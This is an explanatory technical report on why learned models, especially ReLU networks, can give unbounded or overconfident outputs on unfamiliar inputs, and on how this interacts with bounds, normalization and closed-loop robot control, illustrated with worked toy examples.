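# Unbounded outputs of learned systems on unfamiliar inputs, and how they are kept within limits

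## What is an unfamiliar input, and what does it mean for a prediction to be bounded?

A learned model is a mathematical function that a computer has adjusted until its outputs match a collection of examples. The examples cover a limited range of inputs. The model still returns an answer outside that range, because the same arithmetic runs on any numbers, but the answer can be far larger than any in the examples. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) describe a model that uses camera images to set the voltages driving a robot arm. If the images contained pixels brighter than any in the training examples, the model could return extreme voltages and make the arm a safety hazard. The example is hypothetical, but robot arms that act on camera images are common in research, and several groups have tested them under unfamiliar light.

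### What training settles and what it leaves open

The model in the example is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function called the activation. The values from one layer become the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the output. Training measures the average error (the loss) over a finite sample of inputs with known right answers, and changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss.

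A common activation is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, x). It turns negative sums into zero and passes positive ones unchanged, so it has no upper limit. For example, a hypothetical unit converts a pixel's brightness b into a voltage by the rule max(0, 0.1b − 4). Its training images had no pixel brighter than 120, where the unit returns 8 volts. At 255, the top of an ordinary camera's scale, it returns 21.5 volts. If a software update then delivers brightness on a 16-bit scale, which runs to 65,535, the unit can return about 6,550 volts. The training error could not reveal this problem because it was measured only on brightnesses up to 120.

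A network with a low training error can have almost any error outside its training range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained two identical networks on the function sin(x) for x between −π and π, then tested them between π and 3π. One network received x, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x), which repeats every 2π, so its test inputs fell on the same circle as its training inputs. Both networks had an average relative error of 0.3% inside the training range. Outside it, the error stayed at 0.3% for the network that received the pair and rose to 155.9% for the one that received x.

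For any finite window, infinitely many processes agree inside it to any chosen tolerance and differ by any amount beyond it. For example, the sine's degree-nine Taylor polynomial stays within about 1% of the sine across the training window, but at 3π the sine is zero and the polynomial is close to 800. Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how well noisy data can distinguish two processes. Suppose two candidates differ by ε (root mean square) on the window, and a researcher has n samples with noise of standard deviation σ. Any rule for choosing between them then has, for at least one of the two, at most a Φ(√n·ε / 2σ) chance of being right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When √n·ε is small compared with σ, this is barely better than a coin toss, and testing on held-out data from the same window does not remove the limit. Their sine data contained no noise, so in principle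 the data were enough to identify the sine, but the network that received plain x still went wrong.

### Unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input differs from the training data in size, kind or combination of features. The overbright pixel is unfamiliar because its value is larger than any in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists everyday causes such as more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, or a software module that assumes Celsius where the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

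One example of a new kind of input is a Chinese traffic sign in front of a car whose sign detector was developed for the European market. Most training assumes that no classes exist beyond those in the data, which Valdenegro-Toro (2026) calls the closed-set assumption in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can output only those two labels, whatever the photograph shows.

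New combinations of familiar values are harder to notice. Suppose the arm's training images were bright only when the arm was folded and dim only when it was extended. In a bright image of an extended arm, no single measurement is unusual, but the combination is new. Ecologists who use models to map where plants could live call a value outside its own training range *type 1 novelty*, and a new combination of values that are each within range *type 2 novelty*. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* applies both measures to the climates of different populations of a shrub. *Present and Future Climatic Suitability of Castilleja tenuiflora in Mexico* found that most of the future area it studied was within the training range of each of seven climate variables, but cautions that the combinations may still be new. Checking each input against its training range takes little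 computation and would catch the overbright pixel, but it misses type 2 novelty.

Models can be much less accurate on unfamiliar inputs. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes image models that learned concepts with three possible values each, and saw each value in only two combinations. Accuracy was near 100% on familiar combinations and dropped by 60–80% on unseen ones. Training on up to four times as much data of the same kind narrowed the gap but did not close it.

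A model extrapolates when its input lies outside the region its training data cover. A strict definition takes that region to be the convex hull, the smallest region that contains all the data points and the straight line between any two points in it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in data with more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost surely lies outside the hull. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 dimensions, so by this definition the robot arm extrapolates on practically every image, including those it handles well. That makes the strict definition a poor guide to danger. The looser definition, distance from anything like the training data, has no sharp border but is the one that matters in practice.

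Valdenegro-Toro calls failure "almost guaranteed" when a model extrapolates, but the evidence from robots is more mixed. In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), robot policies (models that choose a robot's actions) kept success rates of 90–100% across changes in shadow, colour temperature and a 500-fold range of light intensity. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a real robot arm in *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies*. When they replaced the overhead lights with dimmer ones from the side, the images became about 27% darker at one camera and 35% darker at the other, and the success rate of a standard policy fell from 0.87 to 0.23.

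A third experiment suggests one reason why such results differ. In *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, Cowling (2026) cut the light around a small robot arm to less than a tenth of its normal level and ran four policies ten times each in both conditions. The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 runs in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. Average image brightness fell by only 3% at the front camera and 19% at the wrist camera, most likely because automatic exposure compensated. The policies' input was therefore mostly familiar, even though the lighting in the room was not. Neither real-arm experiment tested the case in the original example, where the light is brighter than in training.

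### Ways for an output to be bad

An output can be too large, plausible in size but wrong, or given with unjustified confidence. The sine experiment has clear examples of the first two. Besides networks, Aguilar and colleagues tried SINDy, a method that searches for a short formula to fit the data. Given plain x, SINDy matched the sine with 0.0% error inside the training window but was off by far more than 9,999% outside it, so its outputs averaged more than 60 for a quantity that never exceeds 1. The network given plain x used the activation tanh, whose values stay between −1 and 1. Its curve levelled off, and its answers were plausible in size but had an error of 155.9%.

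Excessive outputs also occur with real data. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested them on larger ones. A plain network made more extreme predictions on the larger proteins than networks with layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values for each input. The researchers also prove that the outputs of a broad class of plain networks can grow without limit.

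Wrong answers of a normal size may be the more common failure in image tasks. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), some image generators had to draw arrows at angles outside the training range. They drew well-formed arrows, but nearly all were at the nearest angle from training. Similarly, Yang and colleagues cite controlled studies in which changes in lighting made robots fail largely because they misjudged where objects were. A gripper can miss a cup by a few centimetres even when every command it receives is of ordinary size.

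Models that report how sure they are can be more confident than is justified. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU classifiers can give arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) recount in *Exactness at Inference*. The problem also occurs on less extreme inputs. Valdenegro-Toro repeated an experiment that corrupts test images with increasing severity, and for several uncertainty-estimation methods, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy widened as the corruption grew. Confidence is always between 0 and 1, but this limit does not make it accurate.

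This report is mainly about outputs that are too large, partly because engineers can rule them out without knowing the right answer. For example, they can tell that 6,550 volts is too much without knowing the correct voltage for a strange image. The report also repeatedly discusses plausible but wrong outputs, because limits on size leave them in place and sometimes create them. Clipping, which replaces any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself, would turn 6,550 volts into, say, 12, when the right answer may have been 3 or −3.

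### Bounded outputs and Lipschitz bounds

A model f has a bounded output if there is a finite number B, independent of x, such that |f(x)| ≤ B for every possible input x. A ReLU network can be unbounded even though it returns a finite value for every finite input, because its outputs may exceed any fixed B for some inputs. A bound can also be too large to be useful. Proving that the arm's voltage never exceeds 10,000 volts would show that the output is bounded, but it would not make the arm safe.

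Bounded outputs can also be undesirable. Ziomek and colleagues note that for some data, a model should continue a straight trend far beyond the training range, and a bounded model must eventually depart from it.

A different guarantee with a similar name limits how fast the output changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define a function as Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

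distance between f(x) and f(x′) ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

A known value of L is a Lipschitz bound. A function can have a Lipschitz bound even if its output is unbounded. For example, the output of f(x) = x changes exactly as fast as its input, so L = 1, but the output grows without limit as x grows. A function with bounded output can also lack a Lipschitz bound. The value of sin(x²) always lies between −1 and 1, but it oscillates faster and faster as x grows, so no value of L works.

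The distinction is easy to miss because a limited slope is common. ReLU has L = 1, and Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network made of standard layers is Lipschitz, except those with attention layers, which relate the parts of an input to one another in transformer models. The invented unit that returned 6,550 volts has a slope of at most a tenth of a volt per step of brightness, and its output was large because its input was very large.

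A Lipschitz bound does limit the output once the inputs have limits too. If x₀ is a reference input with a known output, then

|f(x)| ≤ |f(x₀)| + L × distance between x and x₀.

For images this bound can be very loose. If each of the 921,600 values in a colour image is on a scale from 0 to 1, the greatest possible distance between two images is √921,600 = 960. With L = 1 volt per unit of distance and a reference output of 5 volts, the output is only guaranteed not to exceed 965 volts. Brau and colleagues also state that the certificates they derive from Lipschitz bounds show that a classifier's prediction is stable under small changes of input, not that it is correct. If the classifier is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees that it makes the same wrong prediction for nearby inputs.

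### Open-loop and closed-loop use

How much harm a bad output does depends on what it affects. In open-loop use, a model's output does not affect the inputs it acts on. A program that estimates ages from a folder of photographs does not change the photographs, and a robot runs open loop while it carries out a planned series of movements without taking in new observations. In a closed loop, the model's output changes the system that supplies its next input. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes control systems, which can influence their surroundings, from most AI systems, which are mainly exposed to theirs. The robot arm is a control system in this sense. One extreme voltage swings it into a posture absent from the training images, and the model then computes the next voltage from an even less familiar camera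 image. Small errors can start the same process. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how they carry a robot into states that its human demonstrators rarely visited, where further errors follow and compound. Feedback also lets a robot correct itself, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that it does not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. Open-loop tests can therefore mislead. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) studied robot policies under errors in their position readings and found that the policy that looked most robust in open loop was the most fragile in closed loop. That policy had seemed resistant to bad readings because it was slow to move toward the object.

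## Why do some networks' outputs grow without limit while others settle at a constant?

Researchers have proved that the outputs of large classes of networks keep growing as the input numbers get larger. They have also measured outputs drifting toward one moderate value in many image and text models as inputs become less familiar. Both findings are sound, and they differ mainly in whether the input is unfamiliar because of its size or its content. Outputs tend to settle when the content of an image changes but its pixel values stay within the usual range.

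### A network worked by hand

One input and two ReLU units are enough to show the growth:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

Suppose the training data run from x = 0 to x = 4 and the network fits them perfectly. Below x = 1, both units return zero, so the network does too. Between 1 and 3, only the left-hand unit is active, and the output rises from 0 to 4. Beyond 3, both units are active, and f(x) = 2(x − 1) − (x − 3) = x + 1. The largest output in the training range is 5, at x = 4, but the network returns 1001 at x = 1000.

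In the other direction, the same network's output stays bounded. It returns 0 at x = −1000, just as it does at x = 0. On the right, the output would stay bounded only if the slopes of the two active units cancelled exactly. Changing the weight on the right-hand unit from −1 to −2 would do this, and the output would stay at 4 for every x above 3. A weight of −1.9 would leave a slope of 0.1, which looks almost flat between 3 and 4 but gives an output of 103.7 at x = 1000.

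### Every ray ends in a straight line

In a ReLU network of any size, each unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a straight-line function of the input. The on/off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides.

Now take one input x and multiply it by a larger and larger number α, as if turning up the brightness of a picture. The inputs αx form a ray. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that every ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The regions are convex, so a ray that has left one cannot come back to it, and there are only finitely many to pass through. In the last region

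f(αx) = α(v · x) + a,

where v and a are constants belonging to that region. The output grows in proportion to α unless v · x happens to be exactly zero.

This leaves open where the last region begins. A network with millions of units could in principle keep changing slope far beyond the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) largely answers the question for very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error. It proves that along any direction v from the origin, the slope approaches a fixed value, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/t at distance t. Roughly, the bound on the error is ten times smaller at ten times the distance. The slope settles because a unit with weights w and constant b is on at the point tv when w · v + b/t is positive. As t grows, b/t approaches zero, and fewer and fewer units are left to switch.

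In practice, these networks' predictions become nearly linear soon after the inputs leave the training range. When Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to their networks' predictions outside that range, R² was always above 0.99, and the pattern held across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

Extrapolating in a straight line can be correct when the target function is linear. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions but did well on linear ones. With suitable settings, they also matched the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray. For a linear target, if the training inputs surround the origin, so that some lie in every direction, a very wide network is guaranteed to converge to the correct function everywhere as the number of examples grows. In d dimensions, 2d examples are enough if one lies along each of d perpendicular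 directions and one lies opposite each of them. The guarantee doesn't hold when directions are missing, and errors were much larger when the researchers held one input fixed or allowed some inputs only negative values. They compare this to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, another case of unseen combinations.

Whether the output is bounded also depends on the activation function. GELU and Swish, which are smooth variants of ReLU, behave like ReLU for large inputs, as Ziomek and colleagues show in an appendix. Tanh is bounded, so if the last layer only adds up tanh units, the output can never exceed the sum of the absolute values of that layer's weights plus its bias. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, tanh networks extrapolated well only when the target was also a tanh function.

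### How training at one input moves the output at another

The ray argument shows that a ReLU network ends in a straight line, but not how steep training will make the line. The standard tool for that question is the neural tangent kernel. Let ∇f(x) be the list of numbers that gives, for each weight in the network, how much the output at x changes per small change in that weight. The kernel multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

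Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

A training step on x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′), so it changes the output at x in proportion to Θ(x, x′). A small correction at a training input can therefore cause a very large change elsewhere. For the simple model f(x) = wx + b, the gradient ∇f(x) is (x, 1), so Θ(x, x′) = xx′ + 1. If the training input is 2, then Θ(2, 2) = 5 and Θ(1000, 2) = 2001, so a step that raises the output at 2 by 0.1 raises the output at 1000 by about 40.

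In an ordinary network the kernel changes as the weights change. In the limit of infinitely wide layers it stays constant throughout training, and there is then a formula for the trained network. Averaged over the random starting weights, the prediction at a new input x is

E[f(x)] = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y = α₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + αₙΘ(x, xₙ).

Here X stands for the training inputs x₁ to xₙ, Y for their targets, and Θ(X, X) for the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. The weights α₁ to αₙ are the values that make the formula reproduce the targets. This method is called kernel regression, and its prediction is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs.

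The one-weight model shows how the sum behaves far away. Give it the training inputs 1 and 2 with targets 1 and 3. Solving for the weights gives α₁ = −4 and α₂ = 3, so

f(x) = −4(x + 1) + 3(2x + 1) = 2x − 1.

Both terms grow with x, but in opposite directions, leaving a remainder of 2x. If both targets are 1 instead, the weights are 2 and −1, and f(x) = 2(x + 1) − (2x + 1) = 1. The growth cancels, so the model returns a constant.

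### Training sets that make the output unbounded

Ziomek and colleagues prove that, for every network in a broad class, there is a finite training set that leaves the network's expected output with no upper limit in size. The theorem covers infinitely wide, fully connected networks without layer normalization whose activation φ satisfies φ(λx) = λⁿφ(x) for every positive λ, with n above 0.5. ReLU meets this condition with n = 1.

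The proof begins with how fast the kernel Θ(λx, x′) grows as λ becomes large. If the activation grows like the nth power of its input and the network has L layers, the kernel grows like λ^(n^L). ReLU has n = 1, so the growth is linear at any depth. An activation that squared its positive inputs would have n = 2, and with two layers the kernel would grow like λ^4.

The growth is strictly positive whenever the angle between x and x′ is less than 90 degrees (that is, their cosine similarity is positive). In a very wide network, the values that two inputs send into a unit behave like a pair of normally distributed variables with some correlation ρ. Ziomek and colleagues write the average product of the two activations as a series in powers of ρ, in which every coefficient is a square times a positive number. If ρ is positive, the sum is too, so the correlation stays positive from layer to layer.

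The next step in the proof is to choose a training set in which all pairs of inputs point in similar directions and at least one target is not zero. Every kernel term in the prediction then grows in the same direction, so the growth can cancel only through the weights α. For a suitable training set, the weights don't cancel it along at least one training input, and scaling up that input makes the prediction arbitrarily large. The one-weight model shows why the theorem guarantees growth for at least one training set but not for all of them. With the same inputs, the model's output grows when the targets are 1 and 3 but not when they are 1 and 1.

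The theorem is about an average over starting weights in an idealized network, and it does not establish how common the bad training sets are. It also does not show that growth requires inputs with similar directions, and measurements in the same paper suggest that it doesn't. For pairs of single numbers between −25 and 25, the values of a ReLU network's kernel rose steadily as the numbers grew in magnitude, even when they had opposite signs. Networks of ordinary size behaved as the theory predicts. ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, fitted to a sine, a line and a parabola, typically continued the trend at the edge of the data. A single layer normalization anywhere in the network gave the output a finite limit, both in the proofs and in these tests.

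Almost all of this work looks at inputs far from zero. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) instead considers a test input near the origin when all the training data lie extremely far away in one direction. For example, a model trained on air pressures around 100,000 pascals might receive a zero from a dead sensor, and that zero can be as far from the training data as an enormous number. This case differs from testing far from zero because the kernel depends on where the origin is, not only on the distance between inputs. The distant training inputs all lie in practically the same direction from the origin, so the kernel values lose nearly all the information that distinguishes them. Kim proves that a very wide two-layer ReLU network then approaches a quadratic curve near the origin, although the curvature can be zero in some directions.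 This is compatible with the straight lines of Xu and colleagues, which appear far from the origin. Kim's result applies only to a small neighbourhood of zero, so it doesn't prove unlimited growth.

### Confidence that approaches certainty

In 2018, before any of these kernel results, Hein and colleagues used the ray argument to prove that a classifier's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves outward in almost every direction. Their only condition, which they consider very weak, is that no two classes have identical slopes within a region. A classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the gaps between scores. Along a ray, each score eventually follows a straight line. If the lines have different slopes, the gap between the top class and the rest grows without limit, even though the probabilities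 stay bounded. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 20 gives more than 99.9999%.

A common correction for overconfidence divides all scores by a constant before the softmax, but a gap between scores that grows without limit still does so after division. Hein and colleagues instead added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for a variant that made the network confident, and trained the network to be unsure about it. The average confidence of a network for handwritten digits on noise images fell from 46% to 10%, the level of guessing among ten digits. But the gap between scores still grew without limit. For a network trained on photographs in ten classes, the researchers had to multiply noise images by a median of 45.3 to reach 99.9% confidence, up from 8.1 with ordinary training. For one trained on photographs in 100 classes, the factor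 was 9.9 with either method. They concluded that only a change of architecture could solve the problem.

The result became part of a wider belief that networks behave erratically and overconfidently on unfamiliar inputs. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had already found that classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, by enough to make confidence useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

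### Predictions that settle at a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, set out to test the belief directly. They found that as inputs became less familiar, predictions became more alike and moved toward a particular value, the optimal constant solution. This is the single prediction f that minimizes the average training loss if the network has to ignore its input:

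f* = the f that minimizes (1/N) · [loss(f, y₁) + … + loss(f, y_N)].

The constant a network settles at depends on the loss it was trained with. With squared error, it is the average of the training targets. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, so 10% each for ten equally common classes. For a model that predicts both a value and its uncertainty, it is the overall average and spread of the training targets.

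The experiments covered eight datasets, including photographs, skin images, faces and product reviews. The image models were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture, and the text models were transformers. Training used a classification loss, squared error or a loss for predictions with uncertainty. Some unfamiliar inputs were artificial, such as photographs with added noise or blur. Others occurred naturally: sketches in place of photographs, skin images from patients in another country, or reviews by different users.

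Kang and colleagues scored how unfamiliar the test inputs were by training a simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs. For images, the classifier used features from a separate, already trained network. The score was the average probability it assigned to test inputs being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means that the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means that the classifier separates them perfectly. Across losses, architectures and types of data, the networks' predictions were closer to the optimal constant solution when the score was higher.

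In models that predict their own uncertainty, the predicted spread rose on unfamiliar images, toward the wide spread of the constant solution, so unfamiliar inputs don't merely make all outputs smaller. Classifier scores alone can't show this, because small scores also look like an even split.

The score has weaknesses, some of which the researchers point out. A test set of one narrow kind of training image would score high because the classifier can easily recognize it, even though the network would handle it well. The score also cannot exceed 1, so if images a hundred times too bright are already perfectly separable from the training set, images a million times too bright get the same score. The score measures how easily a test set can be told apart from the training set, but the proofs of growth depend on the distance between them.

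### Why the constant takes over

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how a network's layers respond to unfamiliar inputs. Each layer receives values, called features, and adds constants, called biases. Training shapes the weights to respond strongly to the few directions in which the features of training inputs vary. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, to which the weights respond weakly. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output.

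For example, suppose a network's last layer receives just two features, h₁ and h₂, and returns 3h₁ + 5. Training inputs have the features (4, 0) or (−4, 0) equally often, so the outputs are 17 and −7, with an average of 5. An unfamiliar input has the features (0.2, 4). This vector is about as large as the training ones, but it lies almost entirely in h₂, which doesn't affect the output. The output is therefore 5.6, close to the average.

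The researchers checked each part of this account on digits at increasing rotations and on photographs with increasing noise. As the shift grew, the signal in the later layers became smaller, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions the weights respond to most. The researchers also computed the network's output with all features at a late layer set to zero, so that only the biases remained. This output closely matched the optimal constant solution. The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and in networks with no normalization, batch normalization and layer normalization.

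*Exactness at Inference* (2026) treats growth and drift toward a constant as two ways of missing the true function. It attributes the drift partly to softmax outputs, which cannot diverge, and to normalization layers, which limit the values inside a network. Both limits are real, but neither can be the main cause, because the drift also appeared in networks without normalization and in models trained with squared error, which use no softmax. Kang and colleagues' measurements instead support the paper's remaining explanation, that little more than the bias determines the output on distant inputs.

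*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) uses the kernel to reach a similar account. It describes a trained network as its starting point plus corrections from the training examples. It reports that a network trained on handwritten digits did poorly on printed ones, and attributes this to unfamiliar inputs receiving "weak or ambiguous corrections" from the training data. Weak corrections would fit a drift toward a constant, but ambiguous ones could produce almost any wrong digit, so the result only partly supports such a drift.

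Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. They altered digit images with a standard attack that makes small pixel changes chosen to increase the network's error the most. The altered images were less familiar than ordinary test images by their score, yet the predictions moved away from the constant, and the features were larger than normal in every layer. Such an attack probably pushes the features toward the directions the weights respond to most.

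The other exception, which did not involve an attacker, was a network that estimated age from faces. Its predictions drifted toward the constant when the images were blurred, but it predicted higher and higher ages when they were speckled with random extreme pixels (impulse noise). The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the drift toward the constant depends on whether an unfamiliar input resembles something the network has learned to respond to, which is hard to know in advance.

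### When to expect growth and when to expect a constant

The toy layer suggests how both findings can be true. Its unfamiliar input had the features (0.2, 4) and gave 5.6. Multiplying those features by 1000 raises the output to 605. Poor alignment with the weights makes the slope smaller, but even a small slope produces a large output if the input is large enough.

Kang and colleagues prove that in deep ReLU networks, features outside one narrow direction lead to small outputs. Their theorem assumes that the networks have no biases and that inputs have length at most 1. Without biases, doubling the input exactly doubles the output. If the restriction on length is lifted, any nonzero output therefore grows without limit as the input is scaled up.

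Hein and colleagues came close to a direct test by trying both kinds of unfamiliar input, within the normal pixel range and scaled beyond it, on the same networks. They trained ordinary classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They measured confidence on smoothed noise images with normal pixel values. For images of plain random noise, they found the smallest factor by which they had to multiply the pixel values to bring confidence to 99.9%. They then clipped the scaled images back to the normal pixel range and counted how many still gave a confidence above 95%.

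| Training data | Average confidence on familiar test images | Average confidence on noise images | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | Share still above 95% after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

All four networks were less confident on noise than on familiar images, as Kang and colleagues would expect, but they became almost certain when the noise was multiplied by a moderate factor, as the ray argument implies. These inputs have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so growth also occurs beyond small examples with one or two inputs.

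In the last column, the images have been clipped so that every pixel has a legal value. They are mostly bleached-out noise that resembles nothing in the training data, but the networks were confident about nearly all of them. The drift toward a constant is therefore only a tendency within the normal pixel range, and a fairly simple search finds exceptions.

Ziomek and colleagues offer a different reconciliation, based on the number of dimensions. Their proof of growth assumes that the training inputs all point in similar directions. They argue that this condition is very unlikely to hold in high dimensions, because most pairs of training inputs there are close to perpendicular. This is true of random directions, whose cosine similarity is typically around 0.7 in two dimensions but only around 0.02 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

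Real images, however, have more in common than random directions do. Raw pixel values are never negative, so the angle between two raw images never exceeds 90 degrees. Even two images of unrelated random noise have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Subtracting the average from the data, which is common practice, makes the argument work better, but photographs remain more alike than random directions. The condition is sufficient for growth but not known to be necessary, so its absence does not show that an output is bounded, and the table suggests that outputs are often unbounded without it.

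In the kernel formulas, an input's size is the average of its squared values, not their sum. If all pixels lie between −1 and 1, this average is at most 1 however many pixels the image has, even if the image is noisy, rotated or in a new artistic style. By contrast, an input consisting of the single number 1000 has an average square of one million. Ziomek and colleagues note that in very high dimensions the kernel is roughly constant for inputs of modest size, growing only for larger ones, and that most unfamiliar images may fall in the roughly constant range.

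Models with a handful of physical quantities as inputs have no built-in range of this kind, but they do not always diverge. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) tested networks that predict the shape of flexible, tendon-driven robots from their design. As the design parameters moved further outside the training range, the error of one simple architecture levelled off, and that architecture became the most accurate at the largest distances. Versions that also predicted the robot's orientation did worse, possibly because a final step that forces the orientation into a valid form amplifies small deviations. The study reports errors but not the size of the outputs, so it is unclear whether the simple architecture's predictions settled or kept following the true shape.

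For an engineer, the type of input alone is a poor guide, and it is more useful to know whether anything limits the input's size. A camera that delivers values from 0 to 255 keeps even a strange scene within the range where predictions tend to settle. Switching to a 16-bit scale, as in the earlier example, can multiply every pixel value by about 257, roughly nine times the largest median factor in Hein and colleagues' table.

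## What does an extreme output do inside a control loop?

The networks in the previous section tended to give moderate outputs when something limited the size of their inputs. In a control loop, the model's outputs help determine its inputs, so one extreme value can lead to another.

The loop has four parts. A sensor measures the state of a physical system, such as the angle and speed of a robot's joint. The model turns the measurement into a command. An actuator, which may be a motor, a valve or an aircraft's rudder, turns the command into movement. The physical system ends up in a new state, which the sensor measures in turn. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe the loop with two equations. In simplified form, they are

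next state = f(state, command, disturbance)

command = π(state, target),

where f is the behaviour of the physical system and π is the controller, or policy. A test on recorded states checks only π. It does not involve f, so it cannot show where the commands would take the system.

As with the robot arm, one extreme command can move the system to a state unlike any in the training data. If the policy's output grows with the size of its input, the next command is even larger. Similar feedback can occur when a reinforcement learner trains on its own estimates, or when a climate simulation passes a network's output to its next time step.

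### Which loops contain learned parts

Schoellig and colleagues review ten years of research on learning in control. The applications include autonomous driving and racing, quadrotors, robot manipulation, power electronics, industrial processes and gradually reducing medication doses. Robotics is especially prominent, with policies learned by trial and error for drone racing and four-legged walking.

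Some systems learn an approximation of f, which a planner uses to predict the results of possible actions and choose a command. An extreme output is then a false prediction, and the planner may respond to it with a strong command. Other systems learn the policy itself, by trial and error or by imitating an expert. The expert can be a planner that is too slow to run in real time. Schoellig and colleagues found only a few hardware applications of that last approach, but one runs on production-grade control units for cars. Engineers also use learning to choose the settings of a conventional controller. If they do this before operation, the learned model is not in the loop when the controller runs, so it cannot return an extreme command.

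The review lists no intrinsic closed-loop guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error without a model of f. It also notes that learned systems' real-world performance depends strongly on how well their training data cover the conditions they meet.

Industry has long relied on much simpler controllers. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used a short formula called PID. These controllers often receive their targets from a more advanced controller in a layer above. A learned model can therefore set the targets without replacing the controller that drives the motor or valve.

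### A controller that recovers from 3 and fails from 4

A small invented system shows how poor extrapolation can turn into a runaway. Its state x is the deviation from a desired position, and

x′ = 0.9x + u,

where x′ is the state one step later and u is the command. With no command at all, the deviation shrinks by 10% per step. A controller learned from states between −1 and 1 gives u = −0.4x, which halves the deviation each time. Outside that range, its output continues with a slope of −2.5. For x above 1 this means u = 2.1 − 2.5x, and the curve below −1 is the mirror image.

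Two ReLU units could cause the change of slope, one switching on above 1 and the other below −1. If both stayed off throughout training, no training step would have changed their weights. Testing on more data from the same range would not reveal them.

| Step | Start at 3 | Start at 4 | Start at 4, command clipped to ±0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | −2.7 | −4.3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 4.78 | 2.48 |
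| 3 | −1.45 | −5.55 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 6.78 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.11 | −8.74 | 0.72 |

At x = 4, the first command is −7.9, almost 20 times the largest command in the training range. It pushes the system in the right direction, but so hard that the system passes zero and reaches −4.3. That state is further from the training data than x = 4, and the next command is 8.65.

The start at 3 also produces excessive commands, but the system recovers. When the deviation |x| exceeds about 1.3, each step moves the system to the other side of zero, with a new deviation of size 1.6|x| − 2.1. Deviations below 3.5 therefore shrink and those above it grow, so a few successful recoveries in testing would not show that the controller is safe when it starts slightly further out.

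Doing nothing would have been better than using this controller at x = 4, because the deviation would have shrunk to 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92. Clipping the command to ±0.4, the range used in training, keeps the push in the right direction and removes the overshoot.

The controller failed because its slope outside the training range was too steep for this system. An unbounded output alone would not have caused the failure. If the slope had stayed at −0.4, the output would still have had no upper limit, but the controller would have halved the deviation from any starting point.

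### Small errors can also grow

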